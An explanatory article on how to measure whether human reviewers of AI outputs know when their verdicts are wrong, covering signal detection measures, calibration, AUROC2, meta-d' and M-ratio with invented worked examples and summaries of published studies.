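# Measuring Whether Human Overseers Know When AI Outputs Are Wrong

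## What a reviewer judges, and what a confidence rating refers to

Human oversight of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. This person, whom researchers call a reviewer or an overseer, looks at a suggested diagnosis, a piece of code, a face match or an answer to a question, and accepts or rejects it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective checks of this kind in high-risk settings. The usual test of effectiveness is how often the reviewer's verdict is right. But reviewers make mistakes too, so it also matters whether they notice when a verdict is likely to be wrong. If they do, they can look again, run a test or hand the case to a colleague. Otherwise, they will pass on mistaken verdicts as confidently as correct ones.

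Psychologists have studied this second ability for more than a century, recently under the name metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Their basic method is to ask people how confident they are in each judgment, then check whether they were less confident in the judgments that turned out to be wrong.

A reviewer might be given 100 AI outputs, five of them wrong, without being told which ones or how many. After each verdict, the reviewer records how certain they are that it is right. To test whether that confidence is lower when the reviewer is mistaken, an evaluator has to define what counts as a mistake and what the confidence rating refers to. Published studies differ on both points, often while using the same words.

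### Verdicts, d' and the criterion

The terms for a reviewer's verdicts come from signal detection theory. Radar researchers developed much of the theory in the mid-twentieth century for operators who had to tell aircraft from noise, and psychologists later applied it to perception and memory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, treating the reviewer as the operator and an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal. Every verdict then falls into one of four categories.

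| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| AI output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

(Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. For a reviewer who has just accepted something, that name is more trouble than it is worth.)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Neither is informative alone, because a reviewer can reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting everything.

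To combine the two rates, the theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts overlap, so some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer rejects whenever suspicion passes a certain line. If suspicion follows a normal curve, with the same spread for right and wrong outputs, then the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

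d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z turns a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion lies, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means that the reviewer rejects wrong outputs no more often than right ones. The place where the reviewer draws the line is the criterion,

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

It is zero when the line is midway between the two averages, negative when the reviewer leans towards rejecting, and positive when the reviewer leans towards accepting.

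In *EduPanel* (2026), for example, a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts rated how far they agreed with AI outputs, some of which contained planted errors. If a rating of 2 or lower counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct outputs. That gives d' = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.13 and a criterion of about 0.72. The experts had some ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and a marked tendency to accept them.

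*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single accuracy score mixes an overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its readiness to reject answers. An overseer that has only become more suspicious can therefore appear to have become better or worse at telling them apart. The study's overseers were language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. When the model under review gave a longer account of its own checking, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%, while the overseers as a group still caught nearly every planted error. An overseer that is too suspicious needs a different remedy from one that cannot see the errors.

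Anyone comparing studies should also check which verdict counts as the hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has it the other way round: a hit is accepting correct AI advice, a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, and only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first decision enter the count. Relabelling leaves d' untouched, since each rate turns into its complement and the two swap places. It reverses the sign of c. So a positive criterion means leniency in one paper and strictness in the next. (The restriction to disagreements is another matter. It changes the sample, and a d' from disagreements alone need not match one from a whole batch.)

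### The deference baseline

Now suppose the reviewer accepts all 100 outputs. The reviewer scores 95% only because the AI was right 95 times, and catches none of the five errors.

The deference baseline is the accuracy a reviewer gets by accepting every AI output, which equals the AI's own accuracy on the batch. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper with the same main title), arrive at the same quantity from the theory of AI-assisted decisions, in which a person who performs at chance should always defer, making the final accuracy equal to the AI's.

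When errors are rare, even a skilled reviewer will find this baseline hard to beat. The following reviewers are invented, but the arithmetic is exact up to rounding.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy, 5% of outputs wrong | Accuracy, 50% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | none to measure | none to measure | 95% | 50% |
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
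| Lenient | 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | 0.84 | 93% | 73% |

The even-handed and lenient reviewers are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Both are less accurate than the rubber stamp when 5% of outputs are wrong, and well ahead of it when half are. If the even-handed reviewer set the criterion to maximize accuracy on the first batch, a d' of 1.68 would yield about 95.5%, only half a percentage point above the rubber stamp, and the reviewer would catch only 18% of the errors. Accuracy on that batch can therefore reflect very little of the reviewer's skill.

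Any accuracy figure therefore has to be reported with the composition of the test batch. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), each volunteer saw nine pairs of faces from different people that an algorithm could wrongly match and three pairs from the same person. A volunteer who accepted every match would have scored 25%.

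The table leaves d' blank for the rubber stamp, the reviewer who accepts everything, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers commonly avoid this by adjusting the rates so that they are never zero. The log-linear correction, which Chen and colleagues apply, adds half a case to each count and one to each total. This is harmless when a batch holds equally many right and wrong outputs, as theirs did, but not when it holds five wrong and 95 right. The corrected hit and false-alarm rates are then 0.5/6 and 0.5/96, which give the rubber stamp a d' of about 1.2. Reporting the raw rates next to d' makes the problem visible.

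### Accuracy, calibration and sensitivity

Confidence ratings bring in two further properties, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, so calculating it doesn't require confidence ratings. A reviewer who gets 80 of 100 verdicts right has an accuracy of 80%.

Calibration is agreement between the level of confidence and the share of judgments that are correct. In the standard example, given by Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, someone who reports 75% confidence over many judgments is well calibrated if 75% of those judgments are correct. If the reviewer who got 80 of the 100 verdicts right writes "80% sure that my verdict is right" next to each one, that reviewer is perfectly calibrated. But the ratings don't help anyone find the 20 mistakes, because every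 verdict has the same rating.

That case may look contrived, since few people write the same number 100 times. But the reviewer could equally well put 70% on half of the verdicts and 90% on the other half, in a pattern that has nothing to do with which ones are right. Average confidence is still 80%, accuracy is still 80%, and the two still match. A reviewer can be well calibrated on average, then, and have no idea which verdicts are mistaken. (Calibration at every level is a stronger property. If 90% of the verdicts rated 90% are right and only 70% of those rated 70%, the ratings do carry information about mistakes. Averages offer no such guarantee.)

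Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their mistaken ones. The 80% reviewer lacks it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe an imaginary quiz-taker who has it but is poorly calibrated. She is 90% confident in each of her correct answers and 80% confident in each of her wrong ones, and she is right only 60% of the time. Her average confidence is 86%, which is far too high, but anyone who noticed that her errors always get the lower rating could identify all of them.

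The quiz-taker's fault is much the less serious of the two for oversight, because a supervisor who learns that "80%" from this person means "wrong" can act on it. Li and Steyvers similarly note that, for AI systems, rescaling confidence scores after the fact can often fix poor calibration but does not add sensitivity. That is because, for any rater, rescaling changes what each number means but cannot separate two verdicts that received the same number.

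Fleming and Lau also explain why reviewers have to rate their confidence in each verdict separately. Suppose an evaluator only asks reviewers at the end of the day how good they are at spotting AI errors, on a scale from one to ten, and compares each answer with the reviewer's results. A large gap might mean that the reviewer was reluctant to give themselves a low mark or was unaware of their mistakes, and the evaluator couldn't tell which from a single number.

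Psychologists distinguish Type 1 from Type 2 performance. Type 1 performance is telling apart states of the world, such as wrong and right outputs, and d' measures it. Type 2 performance is telling apart one's own correct and incorrect judgments, and scores such as AUROC2 and meta-d' measure it. The labels are useful because the word "confidence" appears in studies of both.

### Three kinds of study

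#### (a) How likely is it that the AI is right?

In the simplest design, the reviewer looks at an AI output and rates how likely it is to be right, either as a probability or on a scale, without giving a verdict of right or wrong.

The evaluator, who knows which outputs are right, can then choose a cut-off, treat every output rated below it as rejected, and calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate. Repeating this for every cut-off on the scale and plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 is what guessing would produce, while an area of 1.0 means that every right output was rated above every wrong one.

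Edakoth and colleagues had 801 volunteers untrained in face comparison rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolute certainty that the pair showed different people, through "I am not sure", to absolute certainty that it showed the same person. The researchers coded the answers from −3 to 3, placed six cut-offs between them, and computed d' and c at each. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's decisions, but its thresholds had determined which pairs they saw, so certainty that two faces belonged to different people amounted to certainty that a match would be an error.

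The area under such a curve measures error detection. It is a type 1 quantity, even though it comes from certainty ratings. The volunteers rated how certain they were about the faces, and nobody asked them whether their own judgments were correct.

#### (b) How sure are you of your verdict?

In the second design, the reviewer accepts or rejects the output, then rates the chance that this verdict is correct. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a primary judgment followed by confidence in it as the typical setting for measures of metacognitive sensitivity. Steyvers and Peters also include this order in their definition of confidence, which refers to evaluating one's own decision.

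A reviewer's verdict here can be mistaken in two ways, accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one, and confidence should be low in both cases. A reviewer who is certain that an output is wrong would write down about 5% under design (a), but would reject the output and write down 95% under design (b). An evaluator who confused the two kinds of rating would count a confident, correct rejection as a case of doubt.

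Only this design asks people to assess their own judgments of the AI's output, so only it yields metacognitive sensitivity in the strict sense. *Measuring metacognitive performance* contrasts the ordinary ROC curve with a type 2 curve, which compares people's stated confidence in their correct decisions with their stated confidence in their incorrect ones. The area under the type 2 curve is called AUROC2. Li and Steyvers warn readers not to confuse their area under the curve, which concerns correct and incorrect decisions, with the familiar one from machine learning, which concerns positive and negative labels.

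*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) comes close to the pure form. Participants rated the accuracy of a language model's answers, which were either genuine or contained minor or major hallucinations (fabricated content), and then rated their confidence in those accuracy ratings. But a rating on a graded scale is not itself right or wrong, so a researcher who wanted to measure metacognitive sensitivity from such data would first have to decide which ratings count as accepting an answer.

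#### (c) How sure are you of your final answer?

In much of the research on AI assistance, the confidence rating instead refers to the participant's own final answer, given after seeing the AI's suggestion. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students answered, consulted ChatGPT and answered again, rating their confidence each time. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* likewise collected confidence in a second decision, made after the AI's advice.

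When a person adopts the AI's answer, their confidence in the final answer is also their confidence in the AI's, because the two answers are the same. When they overrule the AI on a yes-or-no question, the relation reverses, so high confidence in their own "no" is high confidence that the AI's "yes" is wrong. When they overrule it on a question with four options, the rating may have no relation to how much they doubt the AI's answer. A person can be certain that the AI picked the wrong option and still give a low rating because they have little idea which of the other three is correct.

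Researchers who use this design therefore need to record whether each participant adopted the AI's answer. The ChatGPT study computes, for each student, the proportion of trials on which the final answer matched ChatGPT's recommendation. A match does not prove adoption, since the student may have held that answer from the start, so the study separately codes trials on which the student switched from a different answer to ChatGPT's. It also codes trials on which the final answer matched a wrong recommendation, where the student's confidence in the final answer refers to an AI error.

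The face-matching study hints at how much adoption matters. Participants who kept a correct answer despite incorrect advice were more confident in their second decision than participants who ended up wrong. Those who switched to the correct answer after correct advice were no more confident than participants who ended up wrong.

A reviewer can also notice an AI error without their final answer showing it. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with planted errors much more than with correct outputs. Yet when they could revise their own ratings of the videos, they changed 21% of their ratings where the AI output was wrong and 17% where it was right. A researcher who saw only the final ratings would have concluded that the experts hardly noticed the errors.

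### Splitting the scale at 50%

Data of type (a) are easier to collect than data of type (b), because they require one question instead of two. Can an evaluator derive type (b) data from type (a) data?

A reviewer's stated probability p that the AI output is right can be converted into a verdict and a confidence in that verdict. If p is above 50%, the reviewer accepts the output with confidence p, and if it is below 50%, the reviewer rejects it with confidence 1 − p, so confidence runs from 50% to 100%. Fleming and Lau describe the same two formats in general terms. Researchers can ask for confidence after a choice between A and B, or they can use a single scale from 1 (sure of A) to 6 (sure of B), on which the two middle points express a weak preference.

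Here are two invented reviewers who each rate ten outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the five right outputs (% likely right) | 90, 90, 90, 90, 10 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 40 |
| Ratings of the five wrong outputs (% likely right) | 10, 10, 10, 10, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 60 |
| Area under the ordinary ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of verdicts after the split | 80% | 80% |
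| Confidence in the eight correct verdicts | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence in the two mistaken verdicts | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that a correct verdict outranks a mistaken one | 0.50 | 1.00 |

After the split, the two reviewers give identical verdicts, so their hits, false alarms and d' are the same. Reviewer A's ratings separate right outputs from wrong ones fairly well but don't show which verdicts are mistaken, while Reviewer B's ratings make the mistakes easy to spot. B also has the higher ordinary ROC area, but someone who saw only A's respectable 0.80 couldn't tell that A's confidence in the verdicts was uninformative.

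However, the recipe's first assumption is that the reviewer would use 50% as the threshold for accepting an output, and many would not. A reviewer who thinks a drug dosage is 80% likely to be right may well reject it, because a wrong dosage can kill. Under the recipe, the evaluator records an acceptance at 80% confidence, although the reviewer would have rejected the dosage, perhaps very confidently. In signal detection terms, the evaluator has replaced the reviewer's criterion with a 50% threshold.

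It also assumes that the scale is symmetrical, so that 30% is as firm a rejection as 70% is an acceptance. Somebody also has to decide how to count ratings of exactly 50%. Edakoth and colleagues' scale has such a midpoint, "I am not sure". Of their two innermost cut-offs, one counts it as "same" and the other as "different". Neither cut-off is wrong, but reporting results under only one of them means deciding for the reviewer which answer an unsure rating stands for.

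The last assumption is psychological. A reviewer who gives a verdict and then rates their confidence in it may not arrive at the same number as they would by placing a single mark on a scale. *Elicitations of Confidence* (Campbell, 2024) sets out to compare these two-stage and one-stage methods, which is reason enough not to assume they are equivalent.

The recipe works especially poorly when errors are rare. A reviewer who knows that the AI is nearly always right may never go below 60%, so the split turns every rating into an acceptance. The hit rate is then zero, and the verdicts are the same as the rubber stamp's. But if the wrong outputs received ratings between 60% and 70%, and most of the right ones 90% or more, the reviewer has a good idea of where the errors are, and only the ratings show it. When every verdict is an acceptance, a verdict is correct exactly when the AI is, so the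 ordinary ROC area and its type 2 counterpart are equal, and in this example both are high.

### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

An experiment can check whether people treat these questions as different by asking the same person both questions about the same output. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) did this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a study of how displaying a language model's uncertainty affects its users. The 192 participants, none of whom had a medical occupation, each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, four of which were correct. They could also follow links and search the web. After each final answer, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the AI's answer and how confident they were in their own. The first rating belongs to design (a) and the second to design (c).

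In the baseline condition, which displayed no uncertainty, participants' confidence averaged 4.25 in their own answers and 3.58 in the AI's. The gap was larger in an exploratory analysis that modelled both ratings together, at 4.28 against 3.24. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people were more confident in themselves than in the AI under every form of display.

Even a perfectly coherent person would show a gap of this kind between confidence in their own answer and confidence in the AI's, though vanity may explain some of it here. On a yes-or-no question, someone who thinks the AI is only 20% likely to be right gives the opposite answer and is 80% confident in it. Such a person's confidence in their own answer never falls below 50%, whereas their confidence in the AI can fall to zero. Baseline participants disagreed with the AI's answer about a third of the time. If they gave the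 two ratings equal values whenever they agreed with the AI, an unremarkable difference of about two points when they disagreed, say a 4 for themselves and a 2 for the AI, would account for all of the smaller gap. The larger gap would need a difference of about three points, which is large for a five-point scale, so some of it may reflect a real preference for oneself.

A study that reported only "user confidence" would give very different results depending on which question users were asked. The difference is clearer when the ratings are separated by whether the AI was right.

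| Baseline condition, scale of 1 to 5 | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answer | 4.20 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| Confidence in one's own answer | 4.48 | 4.08 | 0.40 |

These participants had a fair sense of when the model was wrong if judged by the first row, but hardly any if judged by the second. Both rows describe the same people answering the same questions at the same moment.

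The second row looks so flat because it pools opposite cases. When the AI was wrong, participants accepted its answer 47% of the time and were themselves mistaken. The other 53% of the time, they rejected it and were right, so they had good reason to be confident. The second row therefore doesn't measure metacognitive sensitivity, even though it concerns people's confidence in their own answers. Measuring that sensitivity would require sorting the ratings by whether the participant's answer was correct, rather than whether the AI's was.

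## Turning confidence ratings into sensitivity and efficiency scores

To measure metacognitive sensitivity, an evaluator calculates how much a reviewer's confidence ratings differ between correct and incorrect verdicts. One invented example can illustrate all the commonly used scores. A reviewer checks 200 AI outputs, 100 right and 100 wrong, and after each verdict states high or low confidence that it is correct. The reviewer then checks another 200 outputs of the same kind, this time with an AI assistant that points out possible errors.

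| | Accepts, high confidence | Accepts, low confidence | Rejects, low confidence | Rejects, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, 100 right outputs | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Unassisted, 100 wrong outputs | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Assisted, 100 right outputs | 76 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Assisted, 100 wrong outputs | 12 | 3 | 9 | 76 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume this reviewer treats accepting and rejecting alike, so the rows for wrong outputs mirror the rows for right ones. With the assistant, the hit rate rises from 70% to 85% and the false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 15%. d' therefore rises from 1.05 to 2.07, while the criterion stays at zero. Accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, against a deference baseline of 50%, so the assistant looks successful if we consider only the verdicts.

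### Drawing the type 2 ROC curve

Adding up the cells by whether the verdict was correct gives a smaller table.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, correct verdicts | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Unassisted, mistaken verdicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Assisted, correct verdicts | 152 | 18 | 170 |
| Assisted, mistaken verdicts | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer gave with high confidence. Here it is 100/140, or 71%, without the assistant and 152/170, or 89%, with it. The type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of mistaken verdicts that the reviewer gave with high confidence, which is 30/60, or 50%, and then 24/30, or 80%. (These names invite confusion. A reviewer who confidently accepts a wrong output has produced an ordinary miss and a type 2 false alarm.)

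The evaluator plots the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false-alarm rate and joins the point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). AUROC2 is the area underneath. With a single point, it comes to

AUROC2 = ½ (1 + type 2 hit rate − type 2 false-alarm rate),

which is 0.61 for the unassisted reviewer and 0.55 for the assisted one. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the point would lie on the diagonal and the area would be 0.5.

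Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the area is the share of pairs in which a correct verdict has higher confidence than a mistaken one, with each tie counted as a half. Pairing each of the unassisted reviewer's 140 correct verdicts with each of the 60 mistaken ones makes 8,400 pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in 100 × 30 = 3,000 of them, the mistaken verdict does in 40 × 30 = 1,200, and the remaining 4,200 are ties. The area is therefore (3,000 + 2,100) / 8,400, or 0.61.

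Most studies use more confidence levels than "high" and "low". The evaluator moves a threshold along the scale, as Fleming and Lau describe, treating every rating above it as "high" and calculating a new pair of rates at each step. A four-level scale gives three points. Suppose the unassisted reviewer had used four levels, with the earlier "high" and "low" each split in two.

| | Very sure | Fairly sure | Fairly unsure | Guessing |
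|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 56 | 44 | 21 | 19 |
| Mistaken verdicts | 11 | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Type 2 hit rate, counting this level and those to its left as high | 40% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Type 2 false-alarm rate, counted the same way | 18% | 50% | 73% | 100% |

The area under this curve is 0.65. The reviewer knows no more than before and the middle point is unchanged, but the other two points add area that the straight lines had cut off. AUROC2 values from scales with different numbers of levels are therefore not directly comparable.

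The older alternative is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which was long a standard score in memory research. Gamma uses the same pairs but leaves out the ties. It is the number of pairs in which the correct verdict has the higher confidence, minus the number in which the mistaken one does, divided by the sum of the two. For the unassisted reviewer, that is (3,000 − 1,200)/4,200 = 0.43. For the assisted reviewer, who has 912 pairs of the first kind and 432 of the second, it is 0.36. Gamma was appealing partly because it requires no assumptions about how evidence is distributed in the reviewer's mind. But it changes with a person's general readiness to express high confidence. Fleming and Lau point to simulations in which this alone produced differences in gamma between groups, which a researcher could easily mistake for differences in metacognitive sensitivity.

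### What an ideal reviewer would score

The maximum AUROC2 is 1, but a reviewer who detects errors only moderately well could not get near it, however honest and self-aware they were, so a score of 0.61 may be less poor than it sounds.

As d' rises, confidence separates correct from mistaken verdicts better, even though the reviewer has become no more self-aware. This follows from the model behind d', in which the reviewer rejects an output when suspicion passes a threshold. An ideal reviewer would base confidence on the same suspicion, and would be surest when it falls far from the threshold on either side. A verdict is mistaken when suspicion falls on the wrong side. When d' is low, right and wrong outputs arouse similar suspicion, so mistakes are common and suspicion is nearly as far from the threshold for mistaken verdicts as for correct ones. When d' is high, the two kinds of output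 arouse very different suspicion, so mistakes are rare and usually fall just past the threshold, where confidence is low, while most correct verdicts fall well away from it.

Fleming and Lau describe an extreme case in which someone performs a two-choice task at chance. That person is right half the time by luck and cannot tell from their own evidence which answers are correct.

For a reviewer with a criterion of zero and a finely graded confidence scale, the ideal AUROC2 is about 0.67 at a d' of 1.05 and about 0.81 at a d' of 2.07. The assistant should therefore have raised our reviewer's AUROC2 considerably, but the score fell.

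The same dependence shows up in real data. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* had three language models do three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and rate their confidence in each answer. AUROC2 largely followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek's model had a higher AUROC2 when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral's model had when judging speech or writing, but the order reversed once the researchers took d' into account. The problem is mathematical, so it applies equally to comparisons between two groups of human reviewers, or between one group's ratings with and without AI help.

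### Working backwards to meta-d'

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed the solution that most researchers now use, a measure called meta-d'. For an ideal observer, d' determines how well confidence can separate correct from mistaken verdicts. Running that calculation in reverse gives meta-d', the d' an ideal observer would have needed to produce the given confidence ratings. Meta-d' has the same units as d', so the two can be compared directly.

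The formula for d' assumes a normal curve for each of the two groups, so it does not suit the type 2 rates. The suspicion behind correct verdicts follows only the part of a normal curve that lies on the correct side of the line. Some researchers did apply the formula to type 2 rates, which is simpler and would give z(0.71) − z(0.50) = 0.57 for the unassisted reviewer.

Meta-d' accounts for the cut. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) set out the full model in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. It starts from the same two normal curves of suspicion as d'. The curve for right outputs is centred on −d'/2 and the curve for wrong ones on +d'/2, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the curves.

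A confidence rating with two levels, high and low, adds two lines, one on each side of the criterion c. The reviewer accepts with high confidence when suspicion is below a line a, which is lower than c, and rejects with high confidence when suspicion is above a line r, which is higher than c. Between a and r, the reviewer gives a verdict with low confidence. A scale with k confidence levels needs k − 1 lines on each side of c.

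Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The model then gives the chance of high confidence for each kind of verdict.

| Verdict | Chance that the reviewer gives it with high confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct rejection | Φ(d'/2 − r) / Φ(d'/2 − c) |
| Mistaken rejection | Φ(−d'/2 − r) / Φ(−d'/2 − c) |
| Correct acceptance | Φ(a + d'/2) / Φ(c + d'/2) |
| Mistaken acceptance | Φ(a − d'/2) / Φ(c − d'/2) |

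Each fraction is the area under one curve beyond the confidence line, divided by the area under the same curve beyond the criterion. The first, for example, is the share of rejected wrong outputs that aroused enough suspicion for the reviewer to reject them confidently.

Now the evaluator sets aside the d' that came from the verdicts and lets the number in these formulas vary. For any trial value, and any positions of the confidence lines, the model assigns a probability to every rating that the reviewer gave. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood, and meta-d' is the value that makes it as large as possible. In practice, programs add up logarithms instead. Because our reviewer treats accepting and rejecting alike, the four formulas reduce to two, p for correct verdicts and q for mistaken ones, and the unassisted log-likelihood is

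100 log p + 40 log(1 − p) + 30 log q + 30 log(1 − q).

This is largest when p is 100/140 and q is 30/60, and with only two levels of confidence the model can match both exactly. The matching values are a meta-d' of 1.01 and confidence lines 0.517 either side of zero. Putting them back into the formulas confirms it:

- correct verdicts: Φ(0.505 − 0.517) / Φ(0.505) = 0.495/0.693 = 0.71
- mistaken verdicts: Φ(−0.505 − 0.517) / Φ(−0.505) = 0.153/0.307 = 0.50

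For the assisted reviewer, the best match is a meta-d' of 0.90, with the lines only 0.19 either side of zero:

- correct verdicts: Φ(0.45 − 0.19) / Φ(0.45) = 0.603/0.674 = 0.89
- mistaken verdicts: Φ(−0.45 − 0.19) / Φ(−0.45) = 0.261/0.326 = 0.80

An ideal observer with a d' of 0.90 would get only 67% of verdicts right, while our assisted reviewer got 85%. These figures are compatible because the fit uses only the ratings within each kind of verdict, not the number of verdicts of each kind.

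With a finer scale, the model usually cannot match every point at once, so a computer searches for the best compromise under two conditions. The lines must stay in order, and the criterion must keep its relative position. Maniscalco and Lau measure that position by c/d' and require the same ratio in the fitted model. In their example, d' is 3 and the criterion is 1, which is two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to the wrong outputs' average of 1.5. If the fitted value were 1, the averages would move to −0.5 and 0.5. A criterion left at 1 would then lie beyond both averages, and the model would describe a much more lenient reviewer. Moving the criterion to 1/3 keeps it two-thirds of the way along. Our reviewer's criterion is zero, so the second condition has no effect.

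The fit also handles acceptances and rejections separately instead of pooling them into one type 2 curve, which matters when a reviewer has different confidence standards for the two. In Maniscalco and Lau's example, an observer with a d' of 2 and confidence lines at −1 and 1 gives high confidence to 59% of correct judgments and 14% of mistaken ones. Moving the lines to −1.5 and 0.76 lowers the first figure to 54% and leaves the second at 14%. On a pooled curve, this looks like a loss of sensitivity, but the meta-d' fit treats it as a change in where the person draws the lines. Maniscalco and Lau leave open which reading is better. Reviewers may well have different standards, since they often reject an output because they found a specific fault and accept it because they found none. An evaluator can also fit meta-d' to acceptances alone, which are the verdicts that let AI errors through.

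Moving one reviewer's confidence lines while leaving the evidence unchanged shows the practical benefit most clearly. The middle row below is our unassisted reviewer. The other rows show the model's predictions if the same person gave high ratings more or less readily.

| Share of verdicts given with high confidence | Correct verdicts at high confidence | Mistaken verdicts at high confidence | Gamma | d' formula on type 2 rates | AUROC2 | Meta-d' |
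|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 91% | 81% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| 65% | 71% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 25% | 8% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.01 |

Every score except meta-d' changes when the threshold for reporting high confidence shifts. AUROC2 would remain stable on a fine confidence scale, which is why Fleming and Lau can call it free of bias, but with only two confidence levels it depends on where the single point on the ROC curve falls.

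As in the top row, the assisted reviewer gave high confidence to 88% of verdicts and had an AUROC2 of 0.55. The reviewer's greater readiness to say "high" could therefore explain nearly all of the fall in AUROC2 from 0.61. Meta-d', which removes that influence, fell by only about a tenth.

### Efficiency as a ratio or a difference

Metacognitive efficiency compares meta-d' with d', usually as the ratio meta-d'/d', called the M-ratio. The M-ratio is 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 for the unassisted reviewer and 0.90/2.07 = 0.43 for the assisted one.

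An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as an ideal observer's would be, given how well the person performs the task. A ratio below 1 means that the ratings don't reflect some of the evidence behind the verdicts. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence. A ratio of 0 means that confidence is unrelated to correctness, and a negative ratio means that the person tends to be more confident when wrong. Maniscalco and Lau first applied the method to a visual task in which people chose between two intervals, and found metacognitive sensitivity close to the ideal but significantly below it.

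M-ratio can exceed 1 because the ideal observer uses only the evidence behind the verdict. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, lists several ways people can do better, such as drawing on hunches or continuing to process what they saw after answering. A reviewer who rejects a piece of code, then rereads it before rating their confidence, has more evidence for the rating than they had for the verdict. An M-ratio of 1.2 might then reflect the order of the questions more than the reviewer's skill at introspection.

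We also can't tell from a low M-ratio alone what caused it. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million judgments by an observer with a d' of 2, adding random noise to the signal behind the confidence ratings but not to the one behind the verdicts. Meta-d' came out at 1.07. Fleming and Lau note that meta-d' also falls when confidence lines shift from one judgment to the next, and the score cannot distinguish the two causes. AI assistance can lower the ratio too. Suppose our reviewer rejects whatever the assistant flags. The flags improve the verdicts, but a bare flag doesn't show how strong the case against the output is, so the reviewer has little to go on when rating confidence. The M-ratio would fall even if the reviewer's introspection were unchanged, and part of the remedy would be a more informative assistant.

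Efficiency can also be measured as a difference, meta-d' − d', which is ideally zero. For our reviewer, it goes from −0.04 to −1.18. The difference is safer when d' is small, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce extreme ratios. Researchers who prefer the ratio often take its logarithm, which gives halving and doubling equal weight. If one reviewer has an M-ratio of 0.5 and another has an M-ratio of 2, their average M-ratio is 1.25, but their logarithms average to 0, which corresponds to the ideal ratio of 1.

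Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, shows how much dividing meta-d' by d' can affect the results. The study gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to one language model stored at two levels of numerical precision. On arts questions, the M-ratio was 0.61 at the lower precision, the worst of four subjects, and 1.54 at the higher precision, the best of the four. The AUROC2 for arts was the best of the four at both precisions. Cacioli attributes the change in M-ratio rankings to the division by d'. That explains about half of the increase for arts, where d' fell by 37% from the lower precision to the higher, but meta-d' also rose by 60%. All of the d' values were below 0.9, low enough that modest changes could alter the ratio substantially.

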